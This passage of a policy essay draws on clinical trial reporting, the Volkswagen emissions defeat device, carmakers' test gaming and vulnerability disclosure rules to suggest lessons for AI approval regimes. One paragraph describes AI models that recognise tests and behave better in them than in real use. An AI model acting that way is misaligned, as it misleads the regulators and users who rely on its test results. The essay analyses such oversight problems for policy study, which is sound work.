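The duty to post results has worked less well than registration. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked how well sponsors had complied since detailed regulations under the 2007 law took effect in January 2017. Sponsors had posted only 41% of results on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today (2020), or 64% including late reports, according to InSight+. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving", and thought lack of enforcement was the likely reason. Regulators could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022, according to Turner and colleagues, who blame a lack of political will.

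Universities, hospitals and government bodies were far more likely than companies to break the rule, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to have results posted on time. These sponsors usually have no product to protect, so many results are probably missing because of neglect or a lack of staff to do the paperwork, and treating every missing result as a concealed failure would often be wrong. Companies may comply more often because they have legal departments and need the FDA's goodwill for their next drug.

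The legal duty to report results also covers fewer trials than it appears to. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 overdue trials without summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but a tracking tool counted only four as breaches of US law, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The true number of breaches was probably higher, because the tool did not yet reflect a February 2020 US court ruling that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017.

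*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results for 46%, but within five years they had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81%. Many of the results missing from the register are therefore public, but readers have to know where to find them.

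### When the FDA says no

Companies have selectively disclosed the regulator's decisions as well as their own data. If an application is badly deficient, the FDA can send a refuse-to-file letter, which means it will not begin a full review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, who worked at the agency, examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021). The companies had publicly disclosed only 16 of them. The letters gave 644 reasons for refusal, most of them scientific, and the companies had disclosed 35.

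In 2025 the FDA began publishing its rejection letters. Investors, doctors and rival companies can now compare a letter with what the company announced, which should make misleading announcements riskier. Publishing the letters doesn't help with trials that a company never submits, such as those for a use it doesn't plan to seek approval for.

### What would carry over to an approval system for AI

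If a government required AI developers to submit safety evaluations before release, officials could learn a great deal that the public did not. The American executive order of June 2026 already does some of this through early access and classified testing. Customers will still depend mostly on what the developer chooses to tell them. The antidepressant trials suggest that what they are told could be badly slanted even if the government's files were complete.

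Filing a plan in advance seems to be the part of the drug system most worth copying. An AI developer could state which version of a model it will test, on which tasks, with how much elicitation, and what score it would consider dangerous. That would make it much harder to drop a bad result or redefine success afterwards.

But AI tests are harder to register than drug trials. Study 329 took years and involved a dozen hospitals, so many people knew it existed. An AI developer can run a test hundreds of times in a day with small changes to the prompts, and most of those runs are ordinary engineering. A register of every run would be useless, but if the developer chose which runs to register, it could practise in private until it got a result it liked. One compromise would be to require the developer to register the tests it will rely on when deciding whether to release a model, and to disclose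 how many earlier attempts it made.

An approval system would also have trouble with uses that emerge later. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and the paroxetine case shows how much can go wrong when a drug is prescribed just outside them. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, and customers will find uses that nobody tested. Regulators would need to require developers to keep reporting findings after release, when, as with Avandia, they have more to lose because the product is already on the market.

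Some AI findings, unlike failed antidepressant trials, would help criminals if published in full. But a regulator could keep the details confidential and still publish a list of the tests it received, with its verdict on each. Outsiders could then compare the list with a developer's own account and see which tests the developer left out, which is how Turner and colleagues counted the missing antidepressant trials.

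## How did cars pass emissions tests and fail on the road?

The drug companies that misled doctors had usually given the FDA their full trial results. Volkswagen misled the regulators themselves, with accurate measurements. Its diesel cars met the American pollution limit in the laboratory because their software detected when they were being tested.

### A test that software can recognise

In a laboratory emissions test, a car's driving wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds, called a drive cycle, shown on a screen. Instruments measure the exhaust gases, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Every car follows the same cycle so that regulators can compare cars fairly and repeat a disputed test. Regulators publish the cycle because makers need to know what test their cars must pass.

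Engine software can easily recognise a laboratory test that follows a fixed pattern. In the cycle that European laboratories used until the reforms of 2017 and 2018, a car covered about 1 kilometre in the first 195 seconds, then repeated the same stops and starts three more times. A car in ordinary traffic would almost never match that pattern. Engine computers already track speed and time, so a programmer only has to make the software compare them with the published cycle. Another strong clue is that the steering wheel doesn't turn during the test.

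Volkswagen's engineers used such clues to give the cars two modes. If the software detected a test, it ran the emissions controls fully and the car met the limit. Otherwise it cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as American rules allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Regulators call this kind of software a defeat device. The company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true in its plea agreement.

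### Why Volkswagen cheated

Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the United States in 2006. The American NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, about a quarter of the limit Europe introduced in 2009. Diesel engines burn fuel at high temperatures with plenty of spare air, which makes them efficient but also produces NOx. A carmaker can trap the NOx, which uses extra fuel, or neutralise it by injecting urea into the exhaust, which requires a tank, more hardware and regular refills. Slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University laboratory that later tested the cars, describe the difficulty of meeting the limit while keeping down engine costs, running costs and warranty claims.

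Volkswagen's staff concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the emissions limit and attracted enough American buyers. But selling "clean diesel" in the United States was an important goal for management, so giving up was unattractive. According to the American indictment, employees disagreed about the project at a meeting, and the head of engine development let it go ahead knowing that the cars would pass the test only because of the software.

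An honest test would certainly have kept these cars off the American market. Cheating would hurt the company only if somebody measured the cars on the road, and no American approval test for passenger cars required that at the time. The managers probably thought such measurements were unlikely, and they were right for six years of sales.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also had the software use steering-wheel angle to help detect tests. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that this update would improve durability and emissions.

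### How a road test exposed the software

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the study that exposed Volkswagen. The ICCT had expected American diesels to be clean because they had to meet a strict limit, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It asked for European-based diesels with two kinds of NOx control. The West Virginia team proposed a plan costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

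The team put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on routes in California. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to WVU Today (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit, so the equipment and the routes could not easily explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

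The report by Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) identified the cars only by letters and did not accuse anyone of cheating. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent about 18 months asking Volkswagen for an explanation. Volkswagen employees supplied test data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company claimed to have fixed the problem in a recall, but CARB tested cars itself and found that the recall had made little difference.

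By the EPA's account, Volkswagen admitted the truth only after the two regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. It did so on 3 September 2015, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. Volkswagen had cheated to gain market access, and the threat of losing that access led it to confess. But the threat worked only because an outsider had already found strong evidence. Before the road tests, the regulators' power to refuse approval had only encouraged the company to keep its software secret.

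### What the cheating cost

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion covered measures such as buying back cars and reducing pollution elsewhere. The total is about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars involved, more than many of them cost new.

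Volkswagen had fitted the software to 11 million vehicles worldwide. By July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. An honest withdrawal from the American diesel market would almost certainly have been cheaper.

The managers who made such choices did not bear most of that cost. American courts sent two employees to prison. In Germany, former Audi chief executive Rupert Stadler received a fine and a suspended sentence in 2023 after admitting to fraud by negligence (Fortune, 2025). Volkswagen had earlier settled its own claim against him for €4.1 million, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, 2026). A court in Celle declared the settlement ineffective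 in October 2026 (n-tv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026).

A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in 2025 and sentenced two of them to several years in prison, but their appeals are still pending. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the last big trial began on 24 November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. The trial of former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, who denies the charges, stopped because of his ill health. Punishment that comes ten or more years after a decision, if it comes at all, probably has little effect on a manager worried about next year's sales.

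### When a gap between test and road is legal

Other makers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT (2014) gathered measurements from 15 new diesel cars over 97 trips and found that they emitted about seven times the European NOx limit on average. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing a road test. So people in industry and government knew about the gap before the Volkswagen scandal, even if they did not know that Volkswagen was cheating.

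A large gap between test and road emissions does not prove that a maker cheated. European tests took place at 20 to 30°C, for example, and many makers programmed their cars to clean the exhaust less thoroughly in colder weather, which they said protected the engine.

In July 2026 the High Court ruled on such programming in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), which involved claims by about 1.6 million British motorists. Both sides agreed that the limits for the approval test did not apply outside it. The judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was therefore not enough to prove that a car had a defeat device.

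The judge found banned devices in only three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants. The judge also found that the Mercedes device had not made the emissions controls less effective (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). In November, Mercedes told the court that it owed customers nothing because they had lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

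The European Union's top court reads the law more broadly and treats programming that weakens the controls in normal driving as generally illegal unless it protects against immediate damage or danger. The British judge accepted that more of the devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, would be illegal under a different reading of the law. If claimants have to prove a purpose, makers can sell cars that pollute heavily on the road as long as nobody can show that the programming was aimed at the test. A court that considers only the effect has to decide which driving conditions are normal and how much the programming changed emissions, and the British judge found that testing could not establish the size of that change entirely satisfactorily.

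AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test and specified how it should respond. An AI developer usually writes no such instruction, but a model can learn to recognise the signs of a test during training, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting behaviour should be called intentional. A model that behaved better in tests without its developer intending it would probably not count as a defeat device under the British judge's definition, although its test results could be just as misleading. A developer that noticed the behaviour and kept relying on the results would be much closer to Volkswagen's position.

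### Legal gaming of fuel figures

Carmakers also found legal ways to improve their official figures for carbon dioxide (CO2), which depend almost entirely on how much fuel a car burns. Under the old European rules, a maker could use a specially prepared car when measuring air and rolling resistance, start the test with a full battery, and then declare a result up to 4% below the one it measured. These steps lowered the official figure without saving the customer any fuel. Lower figures were valuable to carmakers because governments based car taxes on them and, from 2012, the European Union fined makers whose new cars exceeded an average CO2 target.

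The ICCT's report series *From Laboratory to Road* compared official CO2 figures with fuel records for more than a million cars, taken from drivers' logs, company fleets and magazines. Real CO2 emissions were about 9% above the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% above them for cars sold in 2016. Drivers who log their fuel are not a random sample, but that would explain a growing gap only if such drivers had changed a great deal over the years. The different sources also mostly showed the same trend.

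The official average CO2 emissions of new European cars fell 31%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016. Adding the ICCT's estimate of the gap between official and real-world emissions for each year gives about 185 and 168, a fall of only 9%. Most of the official reduction therefore did not occur on the road. No maker had to break the law for this to happen. A maker that tested its cars more realistically would have looked worse than its competitors and might have paid fines that they avoided.

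In 2017 European regulators began to replace the old test cycle with a longer and faster one, and tightened the rules on how makers prepare their cars for it. Later ICCT work with German drivers' records found that the gap between test and road results shrank to about 8% for cars sold in 2018 but had grown again to about 14% by 2022. The benefit of a new test therefore seems to fade over time.

### Choosing the examiner

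European rules also let carmakers influence who tested their cars. Before selling a model, a maker needs a type approval, a certificate that the design meets the rules. It could apply to the authority of any member country, and the approval was valid in all of them. Private test houses, known as technical services, often ran or witnessed the tests, and the maker chose and paid them. An authority or test house known to be strict therefore risked losing business to a more lenient one.

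New York State, where private garages test the emissions of cars already on the road, provides good evidence of how strongly such competition affects results. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million inspections at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

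The state limits what garages may charge for an inspection, so garages cannot compete much on price. Competition instead pushed them to be lenient, which most customers like even though it is illegal. The garages probably did not just get cleaner cars, because the researchers accounted for differences between vehicles. Garages also had a reason to be lenient, since they lost customers whose cars failed. The study does not cover European type approval, where there are far fewer examiners and each customer is a large company. The pressure there may have been stronger, because losing one such customer would hurt an examiner more. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and an experiment there found a similar problem.

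The European Union passed a regulation in 2018 that changed type approval from September 2020. Separate rules introduced the new laboratory cycle and a road test, in which portable equipment on the car measures emissions during town, country and motorway driving.

| Part of the system | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | About 20 minutes, with an average speed of 34 km/h | About 30 minutes, with an average speed of 47 km/h |
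| Road test for NOx | None | Required, with an allowance above the laboratory limit |
| Choice of approving country | Up to the maker | Still up to the maker |
| Who pays the test house | The maker | Still largely the maker |
| Checks on cars already on sale | Few | Each country must test a minimum number, and the Commission may test too |
| Fines | Set by each country | The Commission may also fine makers up to €30,000 per car |

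In 2016, the Commission proposed ending direct payments from carmakers to test houses, but the final law did not fully separate the two. It relies instead on audits of the test houses and on the risk that a second authority will check their work.

The road test is harder to recognise than the old one because traffic, weather and routes vary. A car that cleans its exhaust whenever conditions fall within the test's broad limits also cleans it during most ordinary driving. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit, then 1.43 times from 2020. Even with these allowances, diesels approved under the road test have emitted far less NOx than earlier ones in roadside measurements. Makers can still optimise for the permitted range of temperatures and driving styles, so some gap between test and road emissions is likely to remain.

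### Did countries go easier on their own carmakers?

Many Germans suspected that the United States pursued Volkswagen so hard because it was foreign. The study did look for European-based diesels from the start, but European makers sold most of the diesel cars in the United States. A non-profit group began the study, and regulators joined later.

Road testing of heavy diesel engines in the United States grew out of a settlement between the EPA and engine makers, as Kappanna (2015) explains in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*. In that 1998 case, the government accused seven makers, most of them American, of programming about 1.3 million truck engines to pollute more on the highway than in the test. After the Volkswagen scandal, the same laboratory at West Virginia University tested five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler, a partly American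 company, according to Besch, Chalagalla and Carder in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*.

Later civil penalties allow a rough comparison.

| Company and year | Main home | Vehicles | US civil penalty | Penalty per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2017 | Germany | 590,000 | $1.45 billion | about $2,500 |
| Fiat Chrysler, 2019 | Italy and the US | 104,000 | $305 million | about $2,900 |
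| Daimler, 2020 | Germany | 250,000 | $875 million | about $3,500 |
| Cummins, 2024 | US | 630,000 | $1.675 billion | about $2,700 |

The American engine maker Cummins paid about as much per vehicle as the foreign companies, though the figure falls to about $1,700 if we include another 330,000 trucks with undisclosed software. This is fairly good evidence against a strong bias in civil penalties.

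The criminal cases look less even, since Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary and the Japanese truck maker Hino all pleaded guilty, while the American company Cummins faced no criminal charge. But Germany's Daimler faced no criminal charge either, and Volkswagen had lied to regulators and destroyed documents, so the difference may reflect conduct more than nationality. The engine makers in the 1998 case paid civil penalties of only about $64 per engine, but this is weak evidence of leniency towards American companies because the case came almost two decades earlier and the makers also had to spend much more on cleaner engines. At Volkswagen's sentencing, an American official said that emissions standards ensure "a level playing field for companies that play by the rules", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That is a commercial reason for enforcement, but a level playing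 field also protects honest foreign makers.

The evidence that European governments shielded their own makers is stronger. In 2016 Germany reported that some Fiat models reduced their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the laboratory test lasts. Italy, which had approved the cars, replied that they were legal and did not order the changes Germany wanted. The Commission opened a legal case against Italy in 2017. It had already opened cases against Germany, Britain and other countries for failing to penalise Volkswagen, whose cars they had approved.

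Germany was also fairly lenient at home at first. Its motor authority, the KBA, tested 53 diesel models after the scandal and accepted many makers' claims that they cut back exhaust cleaning to protect the engine. It negotiated voluntary recalls of about 630,000 cars, mostly from German companies. But the KBA also issues mandatory recalls, according to Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers. It ordered one for 2.4 million Volkswagens in 2015. German prosecutors later fined Volkswagen €1 billion and Daimler €870 million. French investigators have pursued Renault and Peugeot as well as Volkswagen.

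Home governments thus seem to have protected their carmakers mainly by not looking very hard for problems, and they protected them much less once others had published evidence. A country that suspects a foreign maker has a stronger motive to look, and in Fiat's case Germany reported a problem that Italy had not acted on. But that motive can also lead to exaggerated accusations, so a foreign finding is more convincing when the tester publishes its method and also applies it to its own country's cars.

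## What happens to vulnerability reports when states and markets act on them?

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's software, and software security relies on outsiders even more. Hobbyists, academics and other companies' research teams regularly find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in programs they did not write. Usually only the maker can repair the program, so the finder has to decide whom to tell and when.

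### Telling the maker first

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker about the flaw privately, and the maker prepares a repair, called a patch, before the public hears about it. Customers learn of the danger at about the time they can protect themselves. Finders often set a deadline so that the maker cannot keep the flaw secret for ever. Google's researchers give other companies 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, according to *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022). HackerOne allows up to 180 days in its public programmes.

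Makers used to threaten people who found flaws in their products more often than they do now. A published flaw embarrassed the maker and could help attackers, and the maker could often claim that the finder had broken copyright or hacking laws. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from repeating a talk on taking control of its routers. Public bodies have made similar threats more recently. Scott and colleagues mention that Missouri threatened a reporter with legal action for finding thousands of Social Security numbers exposed on a state website. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge researchers who act in good faith.

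Software makers tend to lose market value when a flaw in their product becomes public. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, examined 147 such announcements. On average, the maker's share price fell by about 0.6% relative to what the wider market's movement would have predicted. It fell by more if the flaw was severe or the maker had no patch ready. An earlier version of the study found that the price fell about as much when the maker had found the flaw as when an outsider had, so makers gained little credit from investors for looking.

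Publication also seems to speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to patch an unrepaired flaw at any given moment once it was public. Suppose the chance of a patch in any week is 4% while a flaw is secret and 10% once it is public. Half of the secret flaws would then be patched within about 17 weeks, and half of the public ones within about seven. The flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully measure, but the effect is large.

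Together, the two studies help explain why coordinated disclosure works. A maker that cooperates can have its patch ready on the day of the announcement, when investors care most about it, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. The system also depends on the penalty being small. A company can tolerate losing 0.6% of its value, but it might respond very differently if a report could shut it out of a whole country's market.

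### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required makers to report a flaw in their product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the rules also forbid researchers from exaggerating how serious a flaw is, and from publishing it before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. The rules apply to foreign companies doing business in China as well.

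If a repair takes 30 days, the ministry will know about the flaw for four weeks before customers can fix it. A government could use that time to protect its own networks. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the ministry's database probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks, if those companies can see the reports. But a government that also hacks other countries can use that time to break into their networks.

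In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of their activity. Chen Zhaojun, who worked on Alibaba Cloud's security team, had privately reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which was the right place to report it because the foundation's volunteers maintain Log4j. By 9 December, Chen had also warned them that others were discussing the flaw.

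The ministry's legal basis is uncertain. The rules' 48-hour reporting duty applies to a product's maker, and Alibaba did not make Log4j. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. Alibaba was also in trouble with the government over other matters at the time. Even so, a Chinese company watching the case would probably conclude that it should tell the ministry about any serious flaw, including one in someone else's product.

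### Who else reads the reports

The ministry must share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partner organisations see reports early. Cary and Del Rosso found on the partner lists the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also found a military contractor that others had connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

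This is good evidence that intelligence officers can get the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them for attacks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The commission advises Congress on the risks of the relationship with China, so it is not a neutral judge. But the ministry's record makes the charge plausible. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry tended to publish the most serious flaws late in a database it ran, probably because its hackers were using them first. The ministry later removed historical data from the database's website.

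Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that the comparison rests on less than a year of data. They also found that the CNCERT/CC database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Researchers probably kept finding such flaws, but the systems' makers may never have heard about them. If the ministry had told the makers, they would have released patches and the flaws would have appeared in the database.

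One foreign company said it was sending the ministry flaws from its own products and getting nothing back, while reports from outside researchers in China had fallen sharply. This is a single unnamed company, but its position is discouraging, because each flaw its own engineers find has to go to a government that may exploit it. The company could avoid that by searching less hard for flaws, or by moving the search to staff outside China and hoping the rule does not apply to them.

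The rule also made foreign companies more careful about what they told Chinese ones. Microsoft gives trusted security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare defences before the patch comes out. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at about the time those companies had received the details. Microsoft blamed groups based in China and investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but it has not publicly shown that any did. In August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners would instead get a written description when the patch came out, so some Chinese defenders now get their warning later.

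### When a trade measure hits the finder

Scott and colleagues tried to measure whether China's rules had reduced the number of flaws that Chinese researchers reported to foreign vendors. They counted the credits that Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat gave for each report. Apple's and VMware's data showed no significant change around the key dates, and F5 had credited no Chinese organisations at all.

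The number of reports Microsoft credited to Chinese organisations dropped suddenly more than a year before the rules took effect, from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, and stayed low. A statistical model based on earlier trends and on reports from other countries predicted about 27 a month after June, but the actual average was about 11.

Nearly all of the fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, which had supplied 691 of the 1,090 Chinese reports before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June, the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed firms. An early draft of China's reporting duty also became public at the start of July, but Scott and colleagues think the American listing is the likelier cause, because a Chinese law should have affected other Chinese companies too, and their reports did not fall at the same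 time. They describe their statistics, however, as a proof of concept.

Uncredited reports to Microsoft rose by a similar amount at the same time and stayed high for about five months. Microsoft publishes a flaw only after repairing it, often months after the report, so most flaws it announced in July must have reached it before the listing. The sudden fall was therefore probably a change in who was credited, and any real loss of reports would have come later, once Microsoft had worked through the backlog. If so, a trade measure against a Chinese company deprived an American one of much of the help it had been getting from its most productive outside finder, and the loss was hard to see because the credits disappeared first.

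### An export control that caught the defenders

Governments have also restricted vulnerability reports by accident. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list because they were worried about European companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. The term meant software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands.

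The members controlled the tools that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, including know-how, but not the software itself. A good vulnerability report often contains such know-how, because it explains how to take over a program so that the maker can reproduce the attack and then repair the flaw. On a literal reading, a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to tell a German company about a flaw in its product. Showing the flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office could have counted as an export under the deemed export rule, which later kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using Fable 5.

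The US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the change in May 2015. Many security companies objected, and the department withdrew the proposal. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. These contests pay researchers to report flaws to the products' makers, so the control had begun to discourage reporting before the United States adopted it.

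Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the Fable 5 order, was a technical expert on the American side when the members renegotiated the text. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she recalls that the original wording would have required licences for the urgent sharing that defenders rely on. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to respond to an attack or to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. American rules based on the new text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

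Her account is a participant's, and the original control had a reasonable aim. But its drafters defined the danger by what the information could do, and the same information can help either an attacker or the maker. The 2017 exemption works better because it depends on who receives the information and why. The order on Fable 5 had no comparable exemption for defenders.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

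Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to report some flaws to governments. This duty is the first part of the Act to apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It also covers products that were already on sale, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report only "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. A single online platform passes each notice to a national response team and, in most cases, to ENISA, the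 EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

| | China's 2021 rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must report | Any security flaw in its product | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe incident |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| When officials get a full description | Potentially long before a patch exists | After a patch or other remedy exists |
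| Who receives it | The industry ministry, which passes it to the police ministry and the national emergency team | A national response team, other affected countries' teams and ENISA |

While the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists said in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would soon hold a running list of unfixed flaws. They warned that spies or criminals could steal the list and that the agencies themselves might use it. They wanted makers to report flaws only after a fix was available, and an explicit ban on using the reports for spying or attacks.

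Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, but the final text addresses part of the objection. In the early warning, the maker need only report that attackers are exploiting a flaw and, where it knows, in which countries it has sold the product. The 72-hour notice describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. A thief or an intelligence officer would gain valuable information about where to look, but no instructions. The response team may also delay passing on a sensitive notice, under conditions the Commission set out in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Neither the article on notices nor the one on their handling contains the ban on spying that the specialists had requested.

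Another safeguard protects the company that reports. Under the European Union's *Article 17 Other provisions related to reporting* (2024), "the mere act of notification" does not increase a maker's liability. A maker that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Werry and colleagues point out that regulators usually will not publish the notices, so reporting honestly does not automatically hurt a maker in the market.

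The protection covers only the act of reporting, so the maker can still be liable for the flaw. National response teams are also supposed to inform the market surveillance authorities, which can restrict sales of a dangerous product or order a recall. A maker that reports a flaw is therefore indirectly alerting the officials who decide whether it may keep selling the product. From December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies, makers will also have to repair flaws during a product's support period.

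Under the Act, the European Union also requires importers to alert the authorities if a product may be risky because of "non-technical risk factors", which can include a foreign government's influence over the supplier. A Chinese manufacturer with an excellent record of fixing vulnerabilities could still face questions about political influence.

The Act is written to avoid discouraging the search for flaws. Under a note accompanying Article 14, flaws found through good-faith testing should not need a mandatory report, so a maker can test its own product without triggering the 24-hour reporting deadline. But under the same note, a flaw counts as actively exploited when the maker establishes that an attacker used it. A maker that does not investigate strange activity on its customers' machines may never establish this, so the rule may encourage a form of deliberate non-testing. An AI rule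 with the same trigger would leave developers free to look for jailbreaks but give them a reason not to find out whether criminals were using one.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the duty works because it is less than three months old, the notices are mostly confidential, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

### Huawei opens its code

Britain's arrangement with the Chinese company Huawei is the closest precedent for a government testing a rival country's AI from the inside. Huawei had sold equipment to British phone networks since the mid-2000s. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined its products and source code for British operators and intelligence officials. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. After members of Parliament questioned the centre's independence,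 the government set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior intelligence official chaired the board, which published a report every year.

The first reports helped Huawei, because until 2017 the board concluded each year that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could offer only limited assurance. In its much harsher report of March 2019, it described serious defects in how Huawei built software and said there had been no material progress on the previous year's problems.

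The board publicly reported that one version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption component, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. An engineer who repaired one copy could easily miss the others. The centre also struggled to show that the source code it inspected was the code running on British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not give consistent results. An AI tester has a similar problem with a model that runs on the developer's servers, since the developer can change the model or its filters after the test.

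British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but the board said it had not yet seen anything to give it confidence in the plan.

### What the reports changed

In January 2020, ten months after the harshest report, the British government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Officials knew the defects well and thought they could manage them. If the defects had been decisive, Britain would probably have excluded Huawei in 2019.

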